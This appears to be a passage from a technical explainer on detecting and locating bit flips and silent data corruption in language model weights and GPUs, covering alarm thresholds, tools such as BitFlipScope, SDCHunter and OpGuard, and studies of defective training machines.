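A threshold can also come from theory. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the rounding error can never exceed

> (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × Σ|xₖ|

where u is the largest relative error from rounding a single result, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit precision. For 4,096 numbers, the limit is 0.00024 times the sum of their magnitudes. Real errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, and Yao and colleagues found that their measured thresholds for transformers were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than theoretical ones.

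That gap leaves room for serious errors. In one experiment, a simulated attacker added small errors throughout BERT-large, an older language model used here to classify text. While staying within the guaranteed limits, the attacker forced a chosen wrong answer in up to 59% of attempts. No attempt succeeded within the measured thresholds, even after the researchers tripled them. Random hardware faults would not produce such coordinated errors, but a loose threshold would still miss many of them.

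Mixing different healthy setups also loosens the threshold. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B when both sides of the comparison used the same GPU and software, but not when they combined results from A100 and H200 GPUs. They excluded one alternative program for running this model from the healthy group because it differed so much from the others. An engineer looking for a faulty GPU should calibrate on healthy GPUs of the same type whenever possible.

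The program also needs a separate check for infinities and NaN. A distance calculated from a NaN is also NaN, and under standard floating-point rules the test "NaN > threshold" is false. Without the extra check, the most obvious faults would raise no alarm. Healthy hardware can also produce infinities when a model's values overflow the number format. Owen and colleagues note that Gemma 3's massive activations are too large for float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, while bfloat16 has a far wider range.

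An engineer can use clean runs to measure how often the test raises a false alarm, but not how many faults it misses. To measure the misses, the engineer can flip known bits in a healthy copy and count the flips that don't trigger an alarm.

### Correcting for many blocks

A test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes less reliable when the engineer repeats it for every block. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 blocks. If their tests are independent, the chance that a healthy model triggers at least one alarm on a given input is

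> 1 − 0.999²⁸ ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8%. Over 100 inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94%. In reality the tests are not independent, since rounding differences pass from block to block and the alarms tend to occur together. This usually makes the rate per input lower, and it can't exceed 28 × 0.1% = 2.8%.

Testing every token separately produces far more false alarms. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 28,000 tests, and an uncorrupted model would trigger about 28 alarms. If the engineer keeps only the largest distance for each block, the threshold must be set from the largest distances in clean runs on texts of similar length.

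The simplest correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 0.1%, each of the 28 blocks may have a rate of only 0.0036%, which puts its threshold at the 99.9964th percentile. A healthy block would exceed that threshold only once in 28,000 inputs, so measuring the threshold directly takes a lot of clean data.

A more practical correction treats all the blocks as one test. For each clean input, the engineer divides every block's distance by the typical distance for that block and keeps the largest ratio. The 99.9th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for the whole model. This method needs only a few thousand inputs and accounts for correlations between blocks.

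If there is too little clean data even for that, the engineer can assume a shape for the noise. In the version of their method that needs no clean copy, Karamat and colleagues assume that extreme values are no more common than a bell curve would suggest. With L blocks and a total false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is then

> √(2 ln(L/α))

standard deviations above the average. For 28 blocks and a rate of 0.1%, this is about 4.5. Real distances may have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the result is best treated as a minimum. Karamat and colleagues themselves use a threshold of between 6 and 8.

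Repeating the test on different inputs also helps, because a corrupted weight should cause alarms at the same block on many of them. In a healthy model, the chance that two independent inputs both trigger an alarm at the same block is at most about 28 × 0.001², or 0.003%. But an engineer who requires a second alarm may dismiss a compute fault that occurs only once in thousands of runs.

### When healthy runs agree exactly

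If two healthy runs always match bit for bit, every clean distance is zero, and so is the 99.9th percentile. Any difference should then raise an alarm. The engineer doesn't need to correct for the number of blocks tested, because rounding can't cause false alarms in any of them.

If 3,000 independent clean comparisons all match exactly, we can be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below 0.1%. This is weak evidence for a test that will run millions of times, so it also matters that the software fixes the order of operations by design.

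The program should compare the raw bits, not the numbers they represent. Under the standard floating-point rules, NaN does not equal itself, so comparing values would report a difference between two identical NaN results. Under the same rules, +0 equals −0, so comparing values would miss a flipped sign bit in a zero.

After an exact test raises an alarm, the other measures can show how many entries changed, by how much, and whether the output probabilities also changed.

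| Situation | Measure | When to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs match bit for bit | Hash or bitwise comparison at every block | Any difference |
| An exact test has found a mismatch, and the engineer wants to know its extent | Mismatch frequency and severity | Not needed, since there is already an alarm |
| Healthy runs differ, and the fault may affect only a few entries | Largest absolute difference, divided by the usual difference for each entry | Above the 99.9th percentile of clean maxima over all blocks |
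| Healthy runs differ, and the fault may affect many entries | Relative L2 distance for each token, keeping the largest | Above the 99.9th percentile of clean maxima over all blocks |
| The two copies scale their hidden states differently | Cosine distance for each token | Above the 99.9th percentile of clean maxima over all blocks |
| A small difference may affect every token, as with the wrong quantization | Relative L2 distance, averaged over tokens | Above the 99.9th percentile of clean averages |
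| The model has massive activations | Separate tests for massive and ordinary entries | A separate threshold for each group, corrected for the extra tests |
| Only the output probabilities are available, or the question is how much harm the fault does | KL divergence, with the suspect model first | Above the 99.9th percentile of clean runs |

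## Tracing a divergence to a corrupted weight

An alarm that points to a single block of Llama 3.2 3B still leaves about 100 million weights to check. BitFlipScope narrows the search in stages, from the block to one of its parts, then to a matrix, a weight and finally a bit. Another version of the method, which works without a clean model, can narrow the search only to a block. Karamat and colleagues posted the method in December 2025 and later revised it. It was on the program of IEEE HOST, a hardware security conference, in May 2026 (*HOST 2026 Program*, session 11).

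### From the block to the bit

The engineer runs the same inputs through both models and calculates the cosine distance between their hidden states after every block. Identical hidden states have a distance of 0. The search starts at the earliest block where the distance exceeds the threshold set from clean runs. If the distance jumps again at a later block, the engineer treats that block as the possible site of a second fault.

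In one test, Karamat and colleagues flipped a bit in block 9 of an 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B. The similarity after that block was 0.85, a distance of 0.15. Harmless rounding gave a distance of 0.000002 in the earlier example of a 4,096-number hidden state.

The engineer then compares the activations inside the block and looks for the part that agrees least. Here it was the feed-forward part's down projection, whose output had a similarity of only 0.55. The paper lists two more cases from the same model:

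| Faulty block | Similarity after the block | Corrupted matrix | Similarity of the matrix's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | Down projection | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.85 | Down projection | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.81 | Up projection | 0.38 |

The hidden states agree better than the matrix outputs because they also contain everything that earlier blocks added, which is still correct.

These similarities imply very large errors. If one weight in the down projection is wrong, only one of the 3,072 numbers in its output for each token is wrong. Let m be the length of the correct output vector and e the error in that one number. If the number was small to begin with,

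> similarity ≈ m / √(m² + e²)

A similarity of 0.55 then requires e to be about 1.5 times m. The one wrong entry is larger than the norm of all the other entries together, and about 84 times the size of a typical entry.

Next, the engineer hashes every matrix in the suspect part of both models, skips those that match, and compares the remaining one weight by weight. The exclusive-or operation (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, then identifies the flipped bit. For a weight that changed from 5 to −123, it gives

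> 00000101 XOR 10000101 = **1**0000000

so the top bit flipped. The hashes should also cover the scale factors of a compressed model, which programs often store separately from the weights.

Comparing activations could avoid most of the weight-by-weight search. Each output number depends on one row of the matrix, so if only output j is wrong, the corrupted weight must be in row j. In the down projection, this leaves 8,192 weights to compare instead of 25 million.

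If only one weight in the row is wrong, the engineer can find it without the clean matrix. The output error is δ·xₖ, where δ is the weight's error and xₖ is its input. Suppose output j is off by −64 for one token and by 25.6 for another, measured in steps of the 8-bit scale. If input k is 0.5 for the first token and −0.2 for the second, δ = −128 accounts for both errors, and flipping the weight's top bit from 0 to 1 changes it by that amount. Checking more tokens would rule out a coincidence. If no single δ fits all of them, several weights may be wrong or there may be a compute fault.

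### Why the first divergence marks the source

An error can only travel forwards, so the first block to disagree is where it entered, but the largest disagreement may come later. The first version of BitFlipScope selected the block with the largest deviation, and in the published cases this was also the corrupted block. But the appendix to the revised version shows why that can't be relied on. If δₗ is the error in the hidden state at block l, then in a healthy block

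> ‖δₗ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 + Lₗ) ‖δₗ‖

where Lₗ limits how strongly the block's attention and feed-forward parts respond to a small change in their input. This allows the error to grow at every block. Suppose a fault in block 9 causes a relative error of 0.1, which then grows by 30% per block. The cosine distance is about half the square of the relative error:

| Block | Relative error | Cosine distance | Rise since the previous block |
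|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (corrupted) | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.0085 | 0.0035 |
| 11 | 0.169 | 0.0143 | 0.0058 |
| 12 | 0.220 | 0.0241 | 0.0099 |

Both the largest distance and the largest rise would point to block 12, which is healthy.

The first alarm can also come from a block after the faulty one, but only if healthy runs don't match bit for bit. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 0.000004, and a fault in block 5 causes a relative error of 0.001 that grows by 30% per block. The error doesn't cross the threshold until block 9. So if every hash in the suspect block matches, the engineer should work backwards through the earlier blocks.

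Inside a block, BitFlipScope looks for the part with the lowest similarity, but here too the corrupted weight may be in an earlier part. A small error in a query can make attention read from different tokens, so the attention output may differ more than the query did. The feed-forward part then receives the wrong input and may differ even more. It is safer to suspect the earliest matrix whose output disagrees, or to hash all seven matrices in the block.

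### When several weights are corrupted

To find several faults in one comparison, Karamat and colleagues treat the cosine distance dₗ as a smooth curve gₗ plus a step of size aₖ at each faulty block k:

> dₗ = gₗ + Σ aₖ, summed over all faulty blocks k up to l

Statisticians call this a change-point problem, because the task is to find where a series suddenly shifts. Subtracting each distance from the next one leaves small changes at healthy blocks and a spike at each faulty one. A block counts as faulty if its change exceeds

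> median + 5 × MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the changes and their own median. Suppose ten blocks have changes of 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 60, 2, 4 and 2 thousandths. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is 7 and only the seventh block counts as faulty.

A second fault with a step of 5 would stay below this threshold. According to the appendix, the method is guaranteed to find every faulty block only if the smallest step is clearly larger than any change caused by an earlier error passing through healthy blocks. The growing error in the table above doesn't meet this condition, because the rise at block 12 is about twice the step at the corrupted block.

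Two errors can also partly cancel. If δ is the error that arrives at a second faulty block and ε is the error that this block adds, both relative to the length of the hidden state, the distance becomes roughly

> ½‖δ + ε‖² = ½‖δ‖² + δ · ε + ½‖ε‖²

If ε points partly against δ, the middle term is negative, and the distance may stay the same or fall at the second fault, contrary to the step model's assumption that it rises.

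Exact runs cause the opposite problem. If the only fault is in block 20 of 28, the distance is zero for the first 19 blocks, so most of the changes from block to block are zero. The median and the MAD are then zero too, and every later rise, however small, counts as a new fault.

A more reliable method is to repair the first fault, run the comparison again and repeat until nothing differs, because the error from the first fault can mask a second.

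Alternatively, the engineer can find all the faulty blocks in one pass by giving each block of the suspect model the hidden state recorded from the clean one, much as Jiang and colleagues overwrite inputs to find software bugs. LM-Fix marks every layer whose output differs from its stored reference, so it must also give each layer a correct input. Otherwise, it would mark healthy layers after the fault. Hashing all the weights avoids this problem.

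Faults in memory may well damage several weights at once. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *RegionAlign*, aimed electromagnetic pulses at an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer with a built-in GPU, while its memory held an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only 12 of 2,500 attempts changed any stored weights, but each of those 12 changed between 8 and 112 weights. Memory encryption is one reason to expect this, since a small change to encrypted data can scramble a whole block of weights after decryption.

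These faults were deliberate, so they don't show how often bursts occur naturally. A burst should be easier to detect than a single flip, and the weight-by-weight comparison would find every changed weight. But neighbouring weights in memory usually belong to the same row, so the calculation with a single δ would no longer work. A burst could also cross from one matrix into the next, which is another reason to hash the whole block.

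### Restoring the clean weights

BitFlipScope repairs the model by copying the corrupted matrix from the clean one. For the down projection of Llama 3.2 3B, this moves about 25 MB instead of the whole model's 3.2 GB. The engineer should check the clean matrix against a trusted digest before copying it, and hash the repaired matrix afterwards.

Attention keys and values stored before the weights were repaired may still be wrong, so the server should discard them and process any unfinished requests again. LM-Fix does this for the user's current prompt.

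If the same bit flips again after the repair, the memory is probably defective, and the engineer should move the model to another device. LM-Fix alerts an administrator when faults keep returning.

The last steps are different if the clean copy uses another number format. Karamat and colleagues say their method tolerates compressed references, but hashes can't narrow the search when the formats differ. Comparing individual weights can still work. If the clean copy has 16-bit weights and the suspect has 8-bit ones, ordinary rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, while a flip of the top bit moves it by 128 steps. To repair the matrix, the engineer would have to compress the clean matrix again with the original settings.

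### How strong is the evidence?

The main test with a clean model covered a 1B and a 3B model. Karamat and colleagues flipped single bits in blocks 3, 5 and 9 of each. In every block they tested the up and down projections and the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values. That makes 30 sites, and the method found the fault at all of them. Replacing the matrix restored the original accuracy in every case. (The paper also reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B with faults in four blocks, but those used the version without a clean model.)

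The full recovery adds little to this result. If only one matrix is damaged, replacing it makes the two models identical, so their accuracy has to be identical too.

Thirty successes are also a small sample. If each site counts as one trial, a method that works only 90% of the time would still succeed at all 30 about 4% of the time. The sites don't include the embeddings, the later blocks, the feed-forward gate matrix, or the attention output matrix, which was one of the most sensitive parts of a block in other studies.

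The bigger problem is that the researchers chose bit flips whose effects anyone using the model would notice. They used GenBFA, an attack method that searches for the most damaging weights by their size and by how strongly the loss depends on them. These flips cut the 3B model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 61.0% to 3.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the damaged model probably failed to give a valid answer to most questions.

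Random flips are rarely this harmful. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with 0.03% of the weight bits flipped at random in each. If all the linear-layer weights were eligible, each trial flipped about 200,000 bits. Even so, perplexity rose above 100 in only 26 trials, and in most of the others it stayed close to normal. When the researchers replayed the faults from the worst trials one at a time, they found that some flips could cause the collapse alone.

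A flip of the lowest bit would be a much harder test for BitFlipScope. It changes an 8-bit weight by one step. If a typical weight is 30 steps from zero, the relative error in the output of the down projection is about

> (1/30) / √(3,072 × 8,192) ≈ 0.000007

This gives a cosine distance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.45 for the flip in block 9. In 32-bit precision, the distance would come out as zero. A bitwise comparison might still catch the fault on the occasional token where the error changes how the output is rounded. The 30 successes don't show whether the method works on faults like this one.

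The efficiency claim is weaker still, because the drop from 1.88 × 10⁹ comparisons to 1.68 × 10⁷ leaves out the forward passes. The calculation's matrix size and number of blocks match the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.2 1B. That model's attention matrices are much smaller, so its blocks contain about 0.97 billion weights, roughly half the paper's count.

Running even one token through the blocks of both copies takes about 1.9 billion multiplications, which is more operations than comparing every weight once. GPUs do these multiplications very quickly, so the count is a poor guide to running time. Timing both methods on the same machine would be more useful.

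### Other methods from 2026

There don't seem to be any independent tests of BitFlipScope yet. Wang and colleagues list it as a possible defence against the faults they studied, but leave evaluating it to future work.

Another approach, which doesn't require a clean copy, is to look for unusually large weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters examined a damaged copy of itself by comparing the largest weight with the median in each matrix that writes to the hidden state. The ratio was 1,397 in the corrupted matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model then capped the largest weights in that matrix and 19 others. This reduced the largest value in the damaged rows from 10.1 to 0.108, close to the original maximum of 0.071.

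This works only if the fault produces an unusual value. A change from 5 to −123 could pass unnoticed, because −123 is a normal value for an 8-bit weight. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) tested a harder case by swapping rows and columns of a matrix, which leaves the same set of values in different places. In repair sessions without a hint about the kind of fault, the AI changed other parts of the model and restored none of the damaged weights. Comparing the matrix with a clean copy would reveal every weight whose value had changed.

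### What a fair test would add

A fair test would choose bits at random from every position, matrix and block, and report separately how often the method detects a fault and how often it finds the right weight. About 1,800 flips would measure a success rate near 95% to within one percentage point. This is manageable, since Tahmasivand and colleagues tested hundreds of times as many per model for LM-Fix.

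The test should also include bursts, pairs of faults in different blocks, and two flips in the same weight. Double flips matter because ECC usually repairs single flips. Huang and colleagues found that double flips were slightly more harmful than single ones. Their Phi model averaged 61.9% across 13 tasks with two flips in one weight and 64.0% with one.

Some trials should use a reference that runs on another type of GPU or stores its weights in another number format. Trials with a different number format matter most, because hashing can't help there.

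Benchmark accuracy is too weak a check on a repair. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) injected compute faults into an 8B medical model while it answered exam questions. Flips in the eight highest bits of a 32-bit sum changed the model's answer in 5.8% of trials, but changed the text it wrote in 84.9%. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) also concludes that a drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe the damage from a flipped weight. A test of BitFlipScope should therefore count a repair as complete only if the hashes of all the weights match those of the clean model.

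## Finding a defective machine by replaying its work on a healthy one

If two runs disagree even though all the weights match their clean digests, the engineer has to look for a defective machine instead of a corrupted weight. The basic test is still to compare against a healthy copy, but a compute fault may not recur for hours, so the engineer may have to repeat the same work many times.

### Fifteen defective machines and their healthy partners

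The 15 machines that Ma and colleagues studied were servers, each with several AI accelerators. A cloud provider had taken them out of service because they failed its tests for silent corruption. Some had passed the same tests earlier and began to fail only after they were used in training.

Each server trained the same model as its healthy partner at the same time, with the same data and random seeds. The XLA compiler fixed the order of all operations.

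The two servers stopped after every attention part and every feed-forward part to keep one error from causing further mismatches. The healthy server counted the entries that differed, and its correct values then replaced those on the defective server. Both servers started the next part from the same numbers, so every mismatch was a new error. They did the same with the gradients as training worked backwards through the model.

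The comparison also had to happen before the accelerators inside a server combined their partial results, because combining them would have spread one accelerator's error to the others.

This first experiment used a model with 16 blocks and the hidden size of Llama 3 8B, and ran for 4,500 training steps. Mismatch frequency, the share of entries that differ, varied widely between machines. On the worst one, Machine 11, an average of 2.9% of the entries in the attention outputs were wrong. Machine 10 was next with 0.5%, and all the others were below 0.002%. Three machines made no errors in this test and three more made errors only while computing gradients, so a test that only ran the model forwards would have missed all six.

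The size of the errors varied just as widely. The highest mismatch severity, which is the average relative error of the wrong entries, was about 2% on Machine 15 and about 10¹³ on Machine 9. The Machine 9 figure occurred in gradients and probably comes from dividing by correct values very close to zero.

Errors also tended to come in bursts. On Machines 7 and 14, most steps had no mismatches, but the frequency of mismatches occasionally jumped. On Machines 10 and 11, mismatches were most frequent in the first few steps, which the researchers attribute to the heavier load on the system when a job starts.

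No block was consistently worse than the others, as one would expect, because the same circuits compute every block. The first divergence shows which block to repair if the fault is in the weights, but for a compute fault it shows only where the circuit failed on that run. The useful information is then which device was doing the work.

### Small errors, drifting weights and a ruined model

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues let errors build up within each training step and copied the correct weights to the defective machine only at the end. They used a full-size model with 32 blocks and measured the relative L2 distance between the gradients from the defective and healthy machines. The largest difference, on any machine at any step, was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. All 15 machines produced some difference, including the three that had made no errors in the first experiment,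 although on one of those it was only about 10⁻¹⁵.

In the third experiment, the researchers left the errors uncorrected. After 2,500 steps the loss curves were still nearly identical to the healthy one, but the weights had drifted apart. Machine 13 matched its partner exactly for about 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Most machines drifted at a similar rate, even though some made millions of times as many errors as others. The researchers conclude that an error mainly starts the drift, and that training itself then pushes the two models towards different solutions. A harmless rounding difference would probably do the same, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to how defective a machine is.

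Different weights do not necessarily make a model worse. To see whether the errors did harm, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of exam-style questions. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the new order changed 6.7% of the model's answers. Ten of the defective machines changed between 3% and 6% of the answers and four changed none, so by this measure these 14 machines did no more harm than reordering the data.

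The exception was Machine 6, where the loss jumped near the end of the CosmosQA run and the finished model got every test question wrong. The model had scored 56% before fine-tuning. Machine 6 also produced a model with zero accuracy on RACE, another reading comprehension test, but its results on the other four tasks were normal. On Machines 4 and 7, the loss jumped in the middle of the CosmosQA run, which left enough training for the models to recover.

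| Machine | Wrong entries in attention outputs | Largest gradient error | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| 2 | None | 0.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% | 89.7% |

Machine 6 ruined two models despite making very few errors in the earlier experiments, while the machine with the most errors produced a good model. The columns come from separate runs with different models, so Machine 6 may have made more errors during fine-tuning than before. Still, errors that look rare or small aren't a good reason to keep a machine in service.

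Matching answers don't prove that a machine is healthy either. Machines 2 and 12 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy machine on all six tasks, although both had failed the provider's tests.

### When the same defect does more harm

Three of the four researchers later tested 12 defective machines while varying the training settings. With standard settings, the final loss was at most 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. They then raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, by a factor of ten. Training still went well on the healthy machine, but the final loss was more than 0.5% higher on five defective ones, and training broke down completely on one machine.

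Training was most fragile early on. When the researchers used the same high learning rate but started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst machine's loss was only 0.05% higher.

Their results on model size matter more for replay, because a small test model can give a clean result on a machine that would corrupt the real one. One machine made no errors while training a model with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, but made some with 2,048. Another trained a model with hidden states of 2,304 numbers without errors, but a model with 6,144 eventually produced NaN results. Larger matrices may use parts of the chip that smaller ones leave idle, or they may load the chip more heavily.

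### From one pair of machines to thousands of GPUs

In a job with thousands of GPUs, giving every machine a healthy partner would double the hardware. One solution is to test machines in groups, as in ByteRobust, an earlier ByteDance system described by Lei and colleagues. ByteRobust treats the cluster as a grid and replays the job on groups of machines along one dimension, then along the other. The faulty machine is the one in both failing groups. This works well for a fault that occurs in every replay, but if a fault occurs in only half of them, both rounds will catch it one time in four.

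Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a system that uses the copies of the model already present in a large training job. Engineers start it when something looks wrong, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash. The location of a crash can be misleading. In one job, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens by expert, and the program stopped a few lines later, in correct code, because two tensors had different sizes.

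Suppose a job trains eight copies of a model. Each copy is too large for one machine, so the job splits its blocks into four consecutive stages and runs each stage on a separate group of GPUs. This is called pipeline parallelism.

1. SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the copies into two halves, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. Both halves receive the same data, so copy 1 processes the same batch as copy 5, copy 2 the same as copy 6, and so on. If the hardware is healthy, the copies in each pair match bit for bit.
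2. Every copy hashes the tensors that pass from one stage to the next. Suppose copies 3 and 7 match after stage 1 but differ after stage 2. One of them must have a fault in stage 2.
3. Two results can't show which copy is wrong, so spare healthy machines run the same batch a third time. If their result matches copy 3, then copy 7 is faulty. The operators remove its machines, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint.
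4. The removed group and a healthy group then repeat the step in which the mismatch occurred, this time hashing every intermediate tensor. The first one that differs identifies the operation that went wrong. SDCHunter also knows which GPU computed each part of each tensor, so it can name the device.
5. Finally, the engineers run the manufacturer's diagnostic tools on that GPU. If it passes, they replay the recorded work over and over until the error recurs.

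The first three stages of this procedure replay fewer than 100 training steps, and the job is usually running again within an hour. The rest of the procedure runs separately from the job and takes less than another hour. Before ByteDance had the system, this kind of debugging took days.

The engineer should consider when a mismatch occurred as well as where, and trust only the earliest one. Once the copies average their gradients at the end of a step, an error in copy 7 can make healthy copies disagree with their partners too.

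All this requires deterministic training. ByteDance keeps the necessary settings on during normal training as well as during replays, because a replay might otherwise use different kernels from the run that failed. Zheng and colleagues report that exact reproducibility cut debugging time by 70%, including for problems unrelated to hardware.

### Why the replay has to use the real workload

The defects are often too specific to show up when a suspect GPU runs a small model or a standard set of multiplications, although those tests would take less compute than a replay. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues list, only four first went wrong in ordinary matrix multiplication. Others first failed in attention, in normalization, or in the operations that handle tokens for a mixture-of-experts model.

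A matrix multiplication test can also miss a defective GPU because of the number format it uses. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in six formats on four defective GPUs. Three failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and three failed in 64-bit. None failed in bfloat16 or float16, the 16-bit formats used for much of a language model's training.

Some faults also depend on the numbers being multiplied. One of the GPUs made 32-bit errors only when its inputs were in certain ranges. Lei and colleagues found the same in the multiplication they had traced to a faulty GPU. When they multiplied its inputs by various constants, the errors occurred only at some scales.

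Running the real model on fewer machines can also change the results, because the software may choose different kernels and divide the work differently. In one test at ByteDance, moving a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128 changed the loss by more than a defective GPU did. SDCHunter avoids this by changing only the number of model copies, so each copy keeps the same stages, kernels and communication order as in the original job.

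### From a wrong tensor to its cause

Once a replay has found a wrong tensor, the positions of the wrong entries can show which part of the chip failed. Lei and colleagues examined a 768-by-2,048 matrix from a defective GPU and found errors at regular intervals in both directions, mostly in groups of four neighbouring entries. This pattern suggested that a single part of the chip had caused them. They added an instruction that recorded which execution unit had computed each entry, and found that every wrong entry came from unit 94. The unit failed only when it used its matrix-multiplication circuits, since its general arithmetic circuits gave correct results on the same inputs.

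Before anyone replaces the GPU, the engineer has to rule out a software bug. A race condition, for example, is a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It can make two runs differ even when they use the same program and data. Like a hardware fault, it can appear in one run and be absent from the next.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes such a case from a job on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance. After more than 3,000 steps, an unusual gradient size set off an alarm. Engineers spent five days repeating runs, switching features off and replacing kernels without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition in the code that computes gradients for the word embeddings. It changed a few rows on one GPU, only for rare combinations of tokens. In the next step, that GPU's wrong weights spread errors to the others.

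Like SDCHunter, OpGuard finds the first point where two runs diverge, but mainly to debug software. It hashes the inputs and outputs of operations such as attention and normalization, lines up the two runs, and reports the first operation where the hashes differ. These operations exist in every version of the training software, so the two runs can use different versions. The developers report that OpGuard helped diagnose 20 problems at ByteDance within eight months. In a separate mode designed for hardware faults, it detected more than 21 cases of silent corruption.

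To tell a race condition from a defective GPU, an engineer can run the same operation many times on several GPUs. A hardware fault should stay with one GPU, while a race can occur on any GPU that runs the code. A few clean runs on a second GPU don't rule out a race, because races can be rare and may depend on small differences in timing. Lei and colleagues also saw a mismatch that looked like silent corruption, but a program had caused it by writing data outside its own area of memory.

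### How many defective GPUs does SDCHunter find?

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Some of these may also be among OpGuard's 21 cases or the 13 faulty GPUs that Lei and colleagues found, because the three systems work together at the same company. Adding the three numbers could therefore count some GPUs more than once.

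The researchers then compared SDCHunter with other methods by counting how many of the confirmed defective GPUs each method could detect, and how many of the errors the researchers deliberately introduced into tensor values it could detect. The table leaves out the methods that monitor logs or the internal values of the training algorithm.

| Method | Confirmed defective GPUs detected | Deliberate errors detected | Average delay for deliberate errors |
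|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Manufacturer's diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for the most revealing inputs | 37.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Watching the loss | 25% (loss and gradient size together) | 16% | 127 steps |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps |

The 100% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the confirmed cases are the GPUs that ByteDance already knew about, and SDCHunter identified them. A defective GPU that SDCHunter missed would be included only if someone had found it another way. The true share could be well below 100%, and it cannot be measured from the study's data.

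The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the stress tests. ByteDance tests its GPUs before using them, so many of the faulty GPUs that a stress test can catch never reach a training job. Lei and colleagues make this point about their own results. The manufacturer's tests caught only two of their eight faulty machines, well below the detection rate of about 70% reported in an earlier ByteDance study, but all eight had passed such tests before entering the cluster.

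The experiment with deliberate errors avoids this problem, because the researchers knew about every error in advance. SDCHunter's 91% is therefore the more useful number. It probably missed the other 9% because those errors disappeared before they reached a boundary between stages. But this experiment only tests whether SDCHunter detects an error that has occurred. A rare hardware fault may not occur during a short replay, which is often the harder problem.

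The loss results agree with those of Ma and colleagues. In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in the model's tensors by up to 10%. Even this moved the loss by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

### Recording more detail can hide the fault

SDCHunter slowed training by between 1.1% and 3.9% in tests with models of 50 and 150 billion parameters on 128 and 512 GPUs. It can run this fast because at first it hashes only the data that passes between stages. Zheng and colleagues also measured what more detailed recording costs:

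| Where the program computes hashes | Added time | Coverage | What a mismatch can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and roughly which operation |
| After every kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the tensor |

Coverage here is probably the share of intermediate results that the hashes check directly. The method can miss far fewer than 94% of errors despite the low figure in the first row, because an error in an unchecked tensor usually changes the tensors computed from it, and one of those will reach a boundary. That would explain how SDCHunter could detect 91% of the deliberate errors.

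Hashing after every kernel makes a run take nearly eight times as long, so SDCHunter first narrows the search to one group of machines and does this only there.

Recording also changes how the chip works and can stop the fault from occurring, which is a worse problem than the delay. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their multiplication tests on two defective GPUs with heavy recording switched on, the error rate fell on both. They also saw NaN results that had not occurred without recording, which made the diagnosis more confusing.

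Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect on Machine 14. When the two servers stopped to compare results after every attention and feed-forward part, the machine made errors in only a few of more than 4,000 steps. When they stopped only once per step, its gradients were wrong in every step. The researchers think the frequent stops made errors rarer by leaving the accelerators less busy. The two experiments also used different model depths and batch sizes, so the stops may not explain the whole difference.

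The two studies used different hardware and different ways of recording, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the effect is real. The engineer needs the most detail in step 4 of the procedure, but recording that much detail makes the fault less likely to appear. If a detailed replay shows no errors, the GPU may still be defective.

One way around this is to record very little in each replay. The engineer first runs the work at full speed and hashes only the final result, to confirm that the fault still occurs. In each later replay, the engineer can hash one intermediate tensor, chosen to halve the range in which the error must lie. With 1,000 kernels, this takes about ten rounds. Each round has to continue until the fault occurs again, so the method works best for frequent faults. It also requires the fault to affect the same kernel each time. If the kernel varies, the engineer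 can still tell which GPU to replace.

### How many replays are enough?

Suppose a defective GPU gives a wrong result in a fraction p of all replays, and each replay is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one error in n replays is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the number of replays has to be

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works well when p is small. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that failed in every replay and others that failed in only 0.000001% of them, so the number of replays needed varies just as much:

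| Share of replays with an error | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
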